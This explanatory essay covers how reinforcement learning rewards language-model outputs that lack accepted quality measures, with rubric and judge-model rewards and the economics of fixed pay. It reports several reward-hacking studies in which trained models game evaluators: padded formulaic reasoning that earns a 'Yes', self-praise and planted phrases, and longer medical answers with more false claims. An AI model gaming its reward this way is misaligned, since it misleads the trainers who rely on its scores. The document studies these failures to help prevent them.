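# Paying for AI outputs that have no accepted quality measure, and the status of human judgement data

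## How training pays for outputs, and which outputs have no accepted measure

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program by trial and error. The program tries something, receives a score for how well it did, and becomes more likely to do whatever scored highly. Since the release of ChatGPT in 2022, reinforcement learning has been a standard stage in training large language models, the programs behind today's AI assistants. Such a model first learns to continue text from a vast number of examples. Developers then sample its answers to many prompts, score each answer, and adjust the model to make higher-scoring answers more likely.

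For a maths problem or a piece of code, a developer can compute the reward by checking the answer. Much of the work people want from these models can't be checked this way. It may take years to find out whether a research proposal was good, and philosophers who know the literature on a moral question still disagree about which essay on it is best. How a trainer should reward such work is an open problem.

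### Reward, baseline and advantage

The model being trained is called the *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible output for a given prompt. In classical reinforcement learning, a policy acts many times in a row (for example, pushing a cart left and right to keep a pole upright), and each action changes the situation for the next. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that training a language model is usually simpler. The prompt comes from a fixed collection, the model writes one complete output, and the episode ends once that output gets a single number, its *reward*.

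A reward of 0.7 means little until one knows what other outputs earn. Trainers therefore subtract a reference level, the *baseline*, and work with what is left, the *advantage*. In its simplest form the update is

change in the policy's parameters ∝ (r − b) × ∇ log π(y | x)

where x is the prompt, y the output, r its reward and b the baseline. The parameters are the model's adjustable internal numbers, and π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to y. The last factor, ∇ log π(y | x), is the direction in which to move the parameters to make y more likely. The bracket is the advantage. If it is positive, y becomes more likely; if it is negative, the step runs the other way and y becomes rarer. A larger advantage means a larger step.

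One common baseline is the average reward of the other outputs sampled for the same prompt. Suppose the policy answers a maths problem four times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For each right answer, the other three rewards average 1/3, so its advantage is +2/3. For each wrong answer, the other three rewards average 2/3, so its advantage is −2/3. If all four answers had been right, each would have received a reward of 1 but an advantage of zero, so the policy would not have changed.

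The effect of a reward depends on how it compares with the baseline. A reward of 0.3 acts as a penalty when the other outputs average 0.6. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in a simplified mathematical setting, where an output whose reward is below the policy's initial average generally does not gain probability. Giving unmeasured outputs a reward of zero is therefore neutral only if the baseline is zero. A neutral reward is possible because a baseline that does not depend on the output adds, on average, no push in any direction.

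### Where the number comes from

Trainers have two usual sources of reward. The simpler is an automatic check, which Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) write in *Soft-SVeRL* as R = 1[y ≡ y*]. The reward is 1 if the output y is equivalent to a reference answer y* and 0 otherwise. For code, a set of tests replaces the reference answer. Training with these checks is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Dash and colleagues describe such rewards as reliable and hard for the policy to manipulate directly. Shang and colleagues are more guarded. They say that maths checkers usually ignore the intermediate steps and sometimes misread an answer, and that no set of tests covers everything a program might do wrong.

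An output can have an automatic measure of quality even when nobody knows the right answer. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions can Improve LLMs* (2026) takes its tasks from programming contests in which nobody knows the best solution, but a computer can run each entry and calculate its score.

The other usual source is a *reward model*, a second network that developers fit to human preferences. People see two outputs for the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The standard way to turn these choices into scores, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that

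P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ))

where rᵢ and rⱼ are the scores of the two outputs. Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of one point predicts that about 73% of choices go to the higher-scored output. Fitting adjusts the network until its predictions match the recorded choices as well as they can. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe ChatGPT followed, developers used about 33,000 prompts to fit the reward model and another 31,000 to train the policy against it.

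Lambert points out that only differences between scores count in this formula, so adding 100 to every score leaves each prediction unchanged. This matters for payment because a reward model can rank outputs, but its scale has no natural zero and no point at which "good" begins. The model is also limited by the judgement of the people whose choices it was trained on. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) states that preferences from non-experts cannot certify expert quality.

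Modern training recipes combine verifiable rewards with scores from reward models. The last training stage of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model that Lambert uses as a reference case, used verifiable rewards for reasoning problems and reward models for general requests. One policy can therefore learn from rewards that mean quite different things, and the update formula doesn't record which source a reward of 0.8 came from.

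When neither source fits the task, trainers often build a substitute that resembles one of them, such as another language model acting as judge or a rubric (a list of criteria with points). Dash and colleagues turn each prompt into a checklist and set the reward to the fraction of items that a language model marks as satisfied. In one example, a prompt sets three conditions (how many bullet points to write, a city to name, a word to avoid), and an answer that meets two of them gets a reward of 2/3. The method works for instructions like these, and raised the score on a standard instruction-following test by up to 11.1 points. But the quality of a short story depends on more than following instructions. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) describes the true objective in creative writing as a hidden quality function for which no verifier exists. Replacing it with a judge, a rubric or a reward model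 introduces the evaluator's bias and limits the trained model to the evaluator's competence. Scores from these replacements are *stand-in scores*, or proxies.

*From RLVR to RLSVR* proposes a way around the problem. It has models play a game in which one player is secretly a spy and the others vote on who it is. The environment assigned the role, so it can check every vote exactly. But this check only establishes whether a vote identified the spy, so somebody still has to judge stories to find out whether practice at the game improves them.

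### What makes a quality measure accepted

A stand-in score and a sound measurement look the same in a training log. To distinguish them, we call a quality measure *accepted* if it meets four conditions: (1) somebody has defined the quality; (2) there is a scoring procedure that other people could follow; (3) there is evidence of *validity*, meaning that the scores track the quality rather than something that tends to accompany it, such as length; and (4) the relevant experts agree to use the measure. Measurement theorists have long debated how to establish validity.

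Checking the final answer to a maths problem easily counts as an accepted measure, but only of whether that answer is correct, not of whether the proof is elegant or even sound. A typical reward model has a scoring procedure, but the quality it measures is whatever a certain group of raters preferred. The usual evidence for a reward model is its ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the output that people preferred. Shang and colleagues found that even their improved versions of this statistic can correlate only weakly with how well a language model performs after training. Even a perfect score would show only that the reward model matched the raters' preferences, not whether those preferences were any guide to quality.

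A grader can give a story the same mark every time and still be marking the wrong thing. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.1 grade short stories out of 100, and found that repeated gradings varied with a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points. This is a finding about *reliability*, which is how far repeated or independent judgements agree, and it doesn't show whether the marks reflect the quality of the stories.

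The condition about agreement is needed even though a measure can be valid before anyone accepts it. A trainer can rarely settle a question that experts have not, and a trainer who rewards outputs by a contested measure takes a side in the dispute. Agreement without evidence is not enough either. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted although the evidence for it was lacking.

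### Four ways to be without one

Researchers often describe work without an accepted measure as "fuzzy". Bowkis and colleagues contrast crisp tasks, where success is verifiable and experts reliably agree, with *fuzzy tasks*, which lack clear evaluation criteria and on which reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy for people to judge. For example, anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even though the rule is hard to write down. Bowkis and colleagues call fuzzy tasks hard to supervise when human judgement of them is systematically flawed. Ye and Benton use "fuzzy" more broadly, for any task that nobody can easily and objectively verify, and they name diplomacy and moral philosophy among the difficult areas. Both definitions are too coarse for deciding what to pay, because they group together tasks that lack a usable measure for different reasons.

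Sometimes a measure exists but is hard to obtain, perhaps because only a few people can judge the work well or because each judgement takes days. Ye and Benton studied this case. They trained a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to write 1,000-word plans for the first experiment in an alignment research project (research on making AI systems behave as intended). The stronger Claude Opus 4.5 played the human expert. Rewarding the small model by the expert's score worked, but took on the order of 100,000 graded samples. Rewarding it by its own grades recovered only 39% of that improvement before performance began to fall. When they repeatedly retrained the small model's grader on new written feedback from the expert, they recovered all of the improvement with a tenth of the expert samples. This is encouraging where the expert's judgement is trustworthy, but the experiment could not test whether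 it was, because the expert's score was also the measure of success.

Everyone may agree that a research proposal should be judged by what comes of it, but the training run ends long before anybody knows. More money can buy more opinions on the proposal in the meantime, but it can't reveal the outcome. In 1880, a trainer who rewarded physics proposals on the best expert advice would probably have rewarded work on the aether too highly, because physicists gave up the aether only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the problem is worse in alignment research. The real test there is whether a powerful system does harm once it is in use, and nobody can safely run that test, so researchers have to judge from indirect signs.

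In other cases the *experts dispute* what counts as good. Two reviewers may both want proposals to be original and feasible but rank the same two in opposite order, because one cares more about originality. However many judgements the trainer buys, they will keep conflicting. Averaging hides the conflict without resolving it. If half a panel gives a 2 and half gives a 9, the average is 5.5, which no member would defend.

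Some qualities, such as depth in an essay or literary merit, have *no agreed definition*. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) describes success on open-ended tasks as often ambiguous, multidimensional and impossible to capture with a single deterministic criterion. Judges may be assessing different things even when their scores match. Two readers who both give an essay 7 have not agreed if one means that it is persuasive and the other that it is true.

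The boundaries between these cases move, and one piece of work can fall under several. *Alignment is not solved*, a January 2026 essay by Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, lists parts of alignment research that people have made measurable, such as automated auditing, in which one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third grades the result. Leike calls this very imperfect but the best available metric of alignment. For some other areas, he suggests writing a rubric, optimising against it, and refining it until it is hard to game. However, he reports little progress on hard fuzzy tasks after much of a year's research, and says his field does not know how to reliably evaluate research taste, the sense of which questions are worth pursuing.

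### One laboratory, three kinds of work

Suppose a laboratory trains one model on maths problems, requests for research proposals, and requests for essays on whether people should be free to sell a kidney.

A checker marks the maths answers, and the laboratory gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. The proposals belong mainly to the "too late" case, though with more money the laboratory could carry out a few of them and see how they turn out. The essays are harder to judge. Some readers value careful argument whatever its conclusion. Others think an essay that reaches the wrong conclusion has failed, but they disagree among themselves about which conclusion is wrong. A checker can confirm that an essay keeps to its word limit and quotes the law correctly. These checks are useful, but an essay can pass all of them and still be bad.

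The same update can use all three kinds of output, but each output it uses needs a reward. The trainer has three options for the proposals and the essays.

The laboratory can use a stand-in score as the reward, for instance by having a judge model mark every proposal and essay from 0 to 1. This costs little and gives the policy something to learn from on every prompt. But it risks reward hacking, where the policy raises its score while the work stays poor or gets worse. Bowkis and colleagues add that training for human approval concentrates the remaining mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. However, Shang and colleagues prove that some errors in a reward are harmless and that a few even speed up learning. Identifying the harmless errors requires some knowledge of true quality, which the laboratory lacks.

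Alternatively, the laboratory can give the essay a neutral reward, which does not depend on how good the essay is and is set to push the policy neither towards that essay nor away from it. The essay is then an *unscored output*. The laboratory avoids rewarding the wrong thing, but the model learns nothing directly about what makes an essay good.

Finally, it can pay for measurement by setting up a separate *measurement task*, with its own pay, in which people or models either assess particular outputs or build and test a way of assessing them. For the proposals, this might mean running twenty of them as small pilot studies and checking whether any reviewer's marks predicted the results. For the kidney essays, it is less clear what it would pay for, at least until somebody says which quality the measurement should capture.

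These options can be combined. For example, the laboratory might give its proposals a neutral reward this year while the pilot studies run. Stand-in scores are common in language model training. Using all three options together, with a rule for choosing between them, is a proposed method rather than an established one. It draws on reinforcement learning, contract economics and measurement theory.

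## What happens when a stand-in score is paid as if it measured quality

Trainers use stand-in scores because they often work, at least for a while. The methods described below all improved the models their developers tried them on, and some of the gains showed up on tests unrelated to the score. The damage tends to come later in training, and a trainer who watches only the score will miss it because the score keeps rising.

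### Points on a checklist

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubric scores to train small language models on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. For each question, a stronger model wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 items with a reference answer in front of it, and labelled each item as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The model in training then wrote 16 answers to the question, and GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, judged them. In one version the reward is

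r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets item j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the item's weight (1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall).

One of the medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give, over the first four hours, to a 65 kg man whose blood is dangerously acidic. The usual formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. Suppose an answer applies the formula correctly, uses the patient's details, and notes that his condition is severe and needs care. It then recommends all 780 units without mentioning overcorrection. This answer meets three of the seven items and earns 2.0 points out of 5.3, a reward of 0.38. If the other answers average 0.3, training makes this dangerous answer more likely.

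A second version, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single mark out of ten, worked best. Compared with training on marks that the same judge gave without a rubric, it raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The smaller gain is better evidence because GPQA-Diamond has right answers, whereas GPT-4o-mini graded HealthBench and had also given the rewards.

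The reference answers also raised the score. In a separate HealthBench experiment, rubrics written with a reference answer led to a score of 35.9%, compared with 32.0% for rubrics written without one and 23.9% for marks given without any rubric. Part of the method's success therefore comes from answers that somebody already trusted, which don't exist for a disputed essay.

### A question put to an evaluator

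A trainer can also skip the rubric and simply ask a model whether the answer is right. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, call their method RLME. An evaluator model reads the problem and the proposed answer, followed by a general question such as "Is the answer correct?" The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the evaluator gives to "Yes":

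r = log p(Yes)

A probability of 0.9 gives a reward of ln(0.9) ≈ −0.11, and a probability of 0.5 gives ln(0.5) ≈ −0.69. With several questions or evaluators, the reward is a weighted sum of these logarithms.

A 4-billion-parameter model went from about 30% correct to over 90% on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, although it evaluated its own answers and the reward never used the true ones. A copy trained on the true answers improved at nearly the same pace.

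The method also helped with a quality that is harder to check, whether a model sticks to a given text even when it contradicts what the model learned earlier. Training on exact-match answers to reading questions brought a model to 61.8% on a test of this kind. Adding a reward for answers that the evaluator considered supported by the text raised this to 70.4%. But average accuracy on the ordinary reading questions fell from 62.1% to 57.0%, and on one set of them, DROP, it fell from 50.7% to 24.2%, below the model's starting accuracy.

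### The model's own confidence

The cheapest stand-in needs no judge at all. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, first fine-tuned a model on samples of good writing. They then rewarded each new text by how probable the fine-tuned model found it, word by word (strictly, token by token, where a token is a word or a piece of one):

r = average of log πₛ(word | the text so far)

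Here πₛ is the fine-tuned model. Researchers had already used such confidence rewards in maths, where a model's more confident answers are more often correct.

In prose, however, the most probable word is usually a dull one. Suppose a story has reached "Her eyes were", and the fine-tuned model gives "blue" a probability of 0.6, "like" 0.3 and "flint" 0.1. The rewards are −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30. A writer who chooses words with those probabilities averages −0.90 here, while one who always chooses "blue" gets −0.51. Wang, Hou and colleagues prove that, for any fixed context, the policy that maximises the reward always picks the most probable word. In their experiments, training on confidence pushed the model towards predictable, less varied text, a failure they call *triviality bias*.

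Their correction adds a bonus for words that the fine-tuned model finds more probable than the same model did before fine-tuning:

r = log πₛ + k(1 − πₛ)^λ × log(πₛ / π_b)

where π_b is the model before fine-tuning, and k and λ are constants. The factor (1 − πₛ)^λ switches the bonus off for words that are nearly certain anyway. If "flint" had a probability of 0.01 before fine-tuning and "blue" had 0.7, then with both constants set to 1 "flint" now earns −0.23 and "blue" −0.57, so the rarer word wins.

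On a test of long-form writing, the original model scored 74.7, the fine-tuned one 83.1, the one trained on plain confidence 84.5 and the one trained on the corrected reward 86.3. Most of the gain came from fine-tuning on samples of good writing, before any training on a reward. On a test that includes continuing a story, plain confidence lowered the score slightly, from 85.8 to 84.7, and the correction raised it to 86.4. Other language models graded both tests, so the scores show that one kind of model judgement agrees with another. The maths results are firmer because the answers can be checked. The average over six maths tests rose from 44.1 after fine-tuning to 48.9 with plain confidence and 50.2 with the correction.

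### Goodhart's law in a maths experiment

Rentschler and Roberts also kept their maths experiment running long after accuracy had stopped improving. The reward kept rising while accuracy fell sharply, because the model had learned how to get a "Yes" for wrong answers. In its answers they found reasoning that had little to do with the problem, padded with repetitions of the final answer and phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

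This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart and usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". At the start of training, the evaluator's "Yes" was a useful sign of correctness, because the model was making ordinary attempts at the problems and the correct ones looked better. But the update formula contains only the "Yes". Once most answers were correct, the model could gain little more reward from correctness, and the remaining differences between answers were probably in their wording. Training then favoured whichever wording got the most agreement from the evaluator. "Yes" had been a useful sign of correctness for the model's earlier answers, but training replaced them with different ones.

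Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, put the same idea into a formula for judge models:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Training raises the stand-in score, and in reward hacking the increase comes from the score's bias. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses the definition of reward hacking from Skalse and colleagues, who proved that if every possible policy is allowed, a stand-in is safe from reward hacking only if it is constant or ranks policies exactly as true quality does. This is one argument for a constant payment.

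Averaging the judgements of several evaluators removes errors that differ between them, but not errors they share. When Rentschler and Roberts averaged the judgements of four models, the reward curve became smoother, but accuracy collapsed as before because the model being trained found formulaic reasoning that most of the evaluators endorsed.

### Lenient judges and rubrics with gaps

The collapse is visible in maths because the true answers are available. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked for the same collapse in medical and scientific answers, where no such check exists. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on rubric scores from one judge, then had a panel of three stronger models from different companies apply the same rubrics to the same answers. The weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues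 had also used, agreed with the panel on 76 to 82% of rubric items. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92%.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers listed the rubric items that the training judge had started to credit and calculated the share that the whole panel rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end most of the model's new credit was undeserved. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. HealthBench scores for the medical runs showed the same pattern. The model trained under the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained under the strong judge was still improving when training ended.

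In about a third of the judges' mistakes, a rubric item asked for several things and the judge credited an answer that supplied only some of them. One item in the bicarbonate rubric, for example, asks for the steps of the calculation and then the reduced dose. The answer that recommended all 780 units should fail this item, but a judge who credits the arithmetic alone raises the reward from 0.38 to 0.51. In the remaining cases, the judge read something into the answer that it never stated, or accepted a related but different claim. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake in almost the same proportions, but only about a seventh as often.

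Buying a better judge may not be enough. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare answers from before and after training in the medical run that used the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it did not. On seven-point scales, the trained model had gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

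The design of the rubrics likely explains this. About 90% of their weight went to items that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and under 9% went to items that check whether claims are true or that forbid something. As training went on, the answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way an answer can be bloated or misleading. Gunjal and colleagues had run into the same difficulty. Removing the pitfall items from their rubrics made no difference to the final score, and they suspected that a model can't easily write good ones.

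The panel's opinion without a rubric is also a stand-in for quality, and Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their panel may share blind spots with the training judges. They had only enough computing power for one run per setting, and their evidence for the cause is correlational. A preference for shorter answers might be a matter of taste, but the drop in factual correctness is harder to dismiss.

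Several groups have tried to limit the damage during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at every step, so the training target keeps changing. The model therefore gains less by gaming any single item, but the method can't add criteria that are missing from the rubric.

### Planted biases

A trainer can't tell from a rising score alone how much of the rise is bias. Wang, Hao and colleagues therefore added a known bias to the reward, so they could see when a model started to exploit it. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on an ordinary rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer contained a chosen feature: certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise, or a fixed layout. They ran each of the four features on two tasks, and the model exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs.

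| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Step at which hacking began | Odds ratio early in training | Test score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Following instructions | Fixed layout | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| Medical answers | Blessings | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| Medical answers | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
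| Medical answers | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |

Training without a planted bonus raised the test score from 31.7 to 33.3 for instructions and from 42.8 to 47.4 for medical answers. All six hacked models scored lower than the models trained without the bonus, and four scored lower than the untrained model.

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers. The model generally found the bonus sooner when the feature went with good work, presumably because training was already making answers with the feature more common. This is a problem because people choose stand-ins that go with good work. Six runs of one small model are limited evidence, but the pattern also held when the size of the bonus changed.

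Checking one judge with another may not catch this problem. The model that had learned to praise itself on the instruction task scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, a general test in which a language model compares answers, while the cleanly trained model scored 8.5. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the hacked style happened to suit that test's judge.

### Errors that do no harm

It would be wrong to conclude that every inaccurate reward spoils training. The helpful errors that Shang and colleagues identified exist because a policy learns fastest from what it already does often. In the simplest version of their setting, each output has a raw score that determines its probability, and this raw score changes at the rate

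probability of the output × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose an excellent output is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and that the policy starts out producing them with probabilities of 0.01, 0.19 and 0.80. The average reward is about −0.64. The excellent output's raw score grows at a rate of 0.016 and the mediocre one's at 0.27, about 17 times faster, because the policy produces the mediocre output more often. The policy comes to produce mostly mediocre outputs and can keep doing so for a very long time. If the trainer wrongly gives the mediocre output −1, only the excellent output's raw score grows, and the policy moves directly towards producing it.

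They observed a related effect in real language models. They gave a model prompts with two constraints and rewarded it with either half a point for each constraint it met or one point only for meeting both. When one constraint was much easier than the other at the start, half points could lead the model to learn only the easy one. This matters for rubrics because a rubric total gives partial credit. In some of their runs, however, half points succeeded where all-or-nothing rewards failed.

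A wrong reward has almost no effect if the policy almost never produces the output it applies to, because the policy rarely gets the chance to learn from it. But the rarity needed at the start of training grows exponentially with the length of the run. Self-praise in the planted-bias experiment seems to fit this, since it did no visible damage for more than 450 steps and then took over.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of research on noisy rewards, gives further reasons not to judge a stand-in by its accuracy alone. It reports that a checklist judge can train a better policy than a specialised reward model despite being less accurate on a standard benchmark. It also reports that reversing the meaning of rubric items cut a score from 23.4 to 2.9, while omitting items did much less damage. A crude stand-in can therefore be useful if it generally rewards the right things.

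None of this helps a trainer who can't tell mediocre outputs from excellent ones. The proofs also assume a simplified policy, a single prompt and exact knowledge of the average reward.

Rentschler and Roberts repeated the long maths run but showed the evaluator the true answer on a small fraction of problems. Accuracy stayed stable throughout when that fraction was 10%, and slipped only a little when it was 1%. The logarithm in the reward may help explain why so few true answers were enough, although they did not test this. When every answer gets a confident "Yes", the rewards are all close to zero and the advantages are tiny. An evaluator shown the true answer might give a wrong answer a "Yes" probability of 0.001, which is a reward of −6.9, so a few such problems can dominate the update.

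### When paying a stand-in is defensible

The evidence supports rewarding a stand-in score when the trainer also has some better evidence of quality and keeps at least part of it out of the reward. The better evidence can be too slow or expensive to collect for every output, because a sample is enough to show whether quality is still rising with the score. Without it, the trainers could not have told the successful runs described above from the ruined ones. A second judge model is a weak substitute, given the results with the four evaluators and on Arena-Hard.

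The trainer also has to be willing to stop. In both the maths experiment and the medical runs with a weak judge, training on the stand-in first improved the model and then made it worse, so stopping at the peak would have kept the gain. Mahmoud and colleagues offer a signal for when to stop that takes little compute. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and they measure the probability it assigns to the same answers without the rubric. When this probability stops rising, training has probably stopped teaching the model the rubric's criteria. In all their runs, the signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. However, it only measures progress towards the rubric. It kept improving to the end of the medical run with the strong judge, even though the panel then preferred the untrained model to the trained one. A trainer who wants to continue past the peak needs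 a new stand-in or fresh expert feedback of the kind Ye and Benton used.

A rubric should also deduct points for whatever makes this kind of work bad. If nobody can write items for those faults, or no judge can apply them, it is safer to pay only for what the other items establish and to describe the result in those terms. For example, a rubric score can support the claim that a model mentions more of the relevant facts, but not the claim that it gives better medical advice.

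The laboratory from the previous section could reasonably use a stand-in score to reward its research proposals, such as a rubric that checks for a testable hypothesis and a realistic budget. It could keep the run short, have a few experienced researchers read a sample of proposals every week without seeing the scores, and stop training if they no longer find the proposals getting better. The results of its pilot studies could serve as anchors, although nobody has shown that this works outside maths. For the kidney essays, it can reward only passing the automatic checks. It has no true answers to reveal for even 1% of the essays, and its readers don't agree, so it couldn't tell when a score for overall merit had stopped working.

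## Why fixed pay can be the best pay: the economics of unmeasured work

Employers have long faced a version of this problem. They can't measure some of what a good employee does, and a bonus tied to what they can measure can draw effort away from the rest. Economists call this a *principal–agent* problem because a principal (the employer) pays an agent (the worker) whose effort the principal can't fully observe. The standard models implied that employers should tie pay to performance, so economists struggled to explain why so many contracts specify a fixed wage. Holmström and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) offered an explanation that holds even when the employer can measure part of the work well.

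Their main example was a dispute over whether to tie American teachers' pay to their students' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed wage because they expected teachers paid by scores to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the narrow skills on the test. Holmström (2016) recalls in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, that investigators found cheating by teachers on a 2009 test at 44 of 56 schools in Atlanta.

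### A teacher with two tasks

Suppose a teacher spends t₁ hours on basic skills, which a test measures, and t₂ hours on higher-order thinking, which nothing measures. The school sees only the test result

x = t₁ + ε

where ε is random error with variance σ². It pays a wage of αx + β, where α is the pay rate on test results and β is the fixed part. The teacher weighs this wage against the private cost of the work, C(t₁, t₂), and against the risk of losing money through bad luck in the test. With r for the teacher's dislike of risk, that risk is equivalent to a loss of ½rα²σ². If the work is worth B(t₁, t₂) to the school, the best contract makes

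B(t₁, t₂) − C(t₁, t₂) − ½rα²σ²

as large as possible, given how the teacher will respond to α. The fixed part β has dropped out because it only moves money from the school to the teacher.

The teacher adds hours on basic skills until one more would cost as much as it pays, and hours on thinking until one more would cost anything at all. If the teacher does some of both, the best pay rate is

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

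B₁ and B₂ are the values to the school of one more hour on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly the cost of an extra hour on each task rises as the teacher does more of it. C₁₂ measures how much an hour on one task raises the cost of an extra hour on the other. The tasks are *substitutes* when C₁₂ is positive and *complements* when it is negative. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) uses the same definitions.

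For each extra hour on basic skills, the teacher spends C₁₂/C₂₂ fewer hours on thinking. The numerator of the formula is therefore the net value of that extra hour, and the denominator lowers the pay rate to allow for risk.

Let an hour on basic skills be worth 1 and an hour on thinking 2, and set C₁₁ and C₂₂ to 1. The best pay rate then depends on how strongly the tasks compete:

| C₁₂ | Best rate when rσ² = 1 | Best rate when rσ² = 0 (a perfect test, or a teacher indifferent to risk) |
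|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | −0.35 | −0.50 |

When C₁₂ is 0.5, each extra hour on basic skills takes half an hour from thinking. That half-hour is worth as much as the hour gained, so the school should pay nothing for test results, however accurate the test. At 0.75 the formula gives a negative rate, but teachers could then raise their pay by lowering the scores on purpose, which takes no effort. The best workable rate is zero again, so the result doesn't depend on the gain and loss being exactly equal.

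The employer can therefore encourage unmeasured work by paying less for the measured work that competes with it. This can mean ignoring a score even when it is perfectly accurate.

### When a fixed wage is best

Holmström and Milgrom also prove a stronger result, using the example of a homeowner who hires a contractor for a renovation. The homeowner can easily measure whether the contractor finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. The best linear contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus if three conditions hold. First, the burden of the work on the contractor depends only on total hours, however they are split between tasks. Second, the job is worth nothing without the unmeasured task. Third, the contractor will willingly do some work without a bonus.

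Suppose that amount is 40 hours. On a fixed wage, the contractor doesn't mind how the hours are divided between speed and care, and so follows the homeowner's wishes. Any bonus for speed, however small, moves all the hours to speed. A penalty for speed moves them all to care and also reduces the total. This holds even if the contractor doesn't dislike risk.

The switch is sudden because of the assumption that hours are perfectly interchangeable, and it is more gradual in the teacher formula. The condition that workers do some work willingly matters more, because a fixed wage would buy nothing if they did nothing without a bonus.

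The evidence for the theory comes from the contracts firms choose. In the electronics industry, difficulty in measuring individual sales was the best predictor that a firm would employ its own salespeople instead of using independent agents. Fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales revenue, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically receive no explicit bonus. These patterns fit the theory but don't rule out other explanations. Holmström and Milgrom themselves suggest that contracts with homeowners may lack deadline clauses because homeowners change their plans so often that such a clause would soon be void.

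An employer with several workers can also separate the tasks. In a model with two identical workers and many small tasks, Holmström and Milgrom find that each task should belong to one person. One worker should get the tasks that are hardest to measure, with weak incentives, and the other should get the easiest, with strong incentives. A school could then pay one teacher a bonus for teaching basic skills and have another teach creative thinking with a lower rate of performance pay or none, so the bonus wouldn't draw time away from creative thinking. Holmström suggests more of this specialisation as one answer to teaching to the test. The model assumes that an employer can group tasks freely, but this often isn't true, since the speed and quality of a single piece of work, for example, can't be assigned to different people.

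### From wages to rewards

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) applied this reasoning to AI. They start from the premise that almost every contract is incomplete, because nobody can foresee every situation, write down what should happen in it, and verify afterwards that it did. They argue that reward functions are incomplete for similar reasons. Designers overlook situations, further design work costs money, and nobody knows how to turn some of the things people value into a reward.

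A person hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase that the contract doesn't mention, because law and custom also require workers to avoid breaking things. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes loses no reward if it breaks the vase. The job includes two tasks, moving boxes and breaking nothing, and the robot's reward covers only the first.

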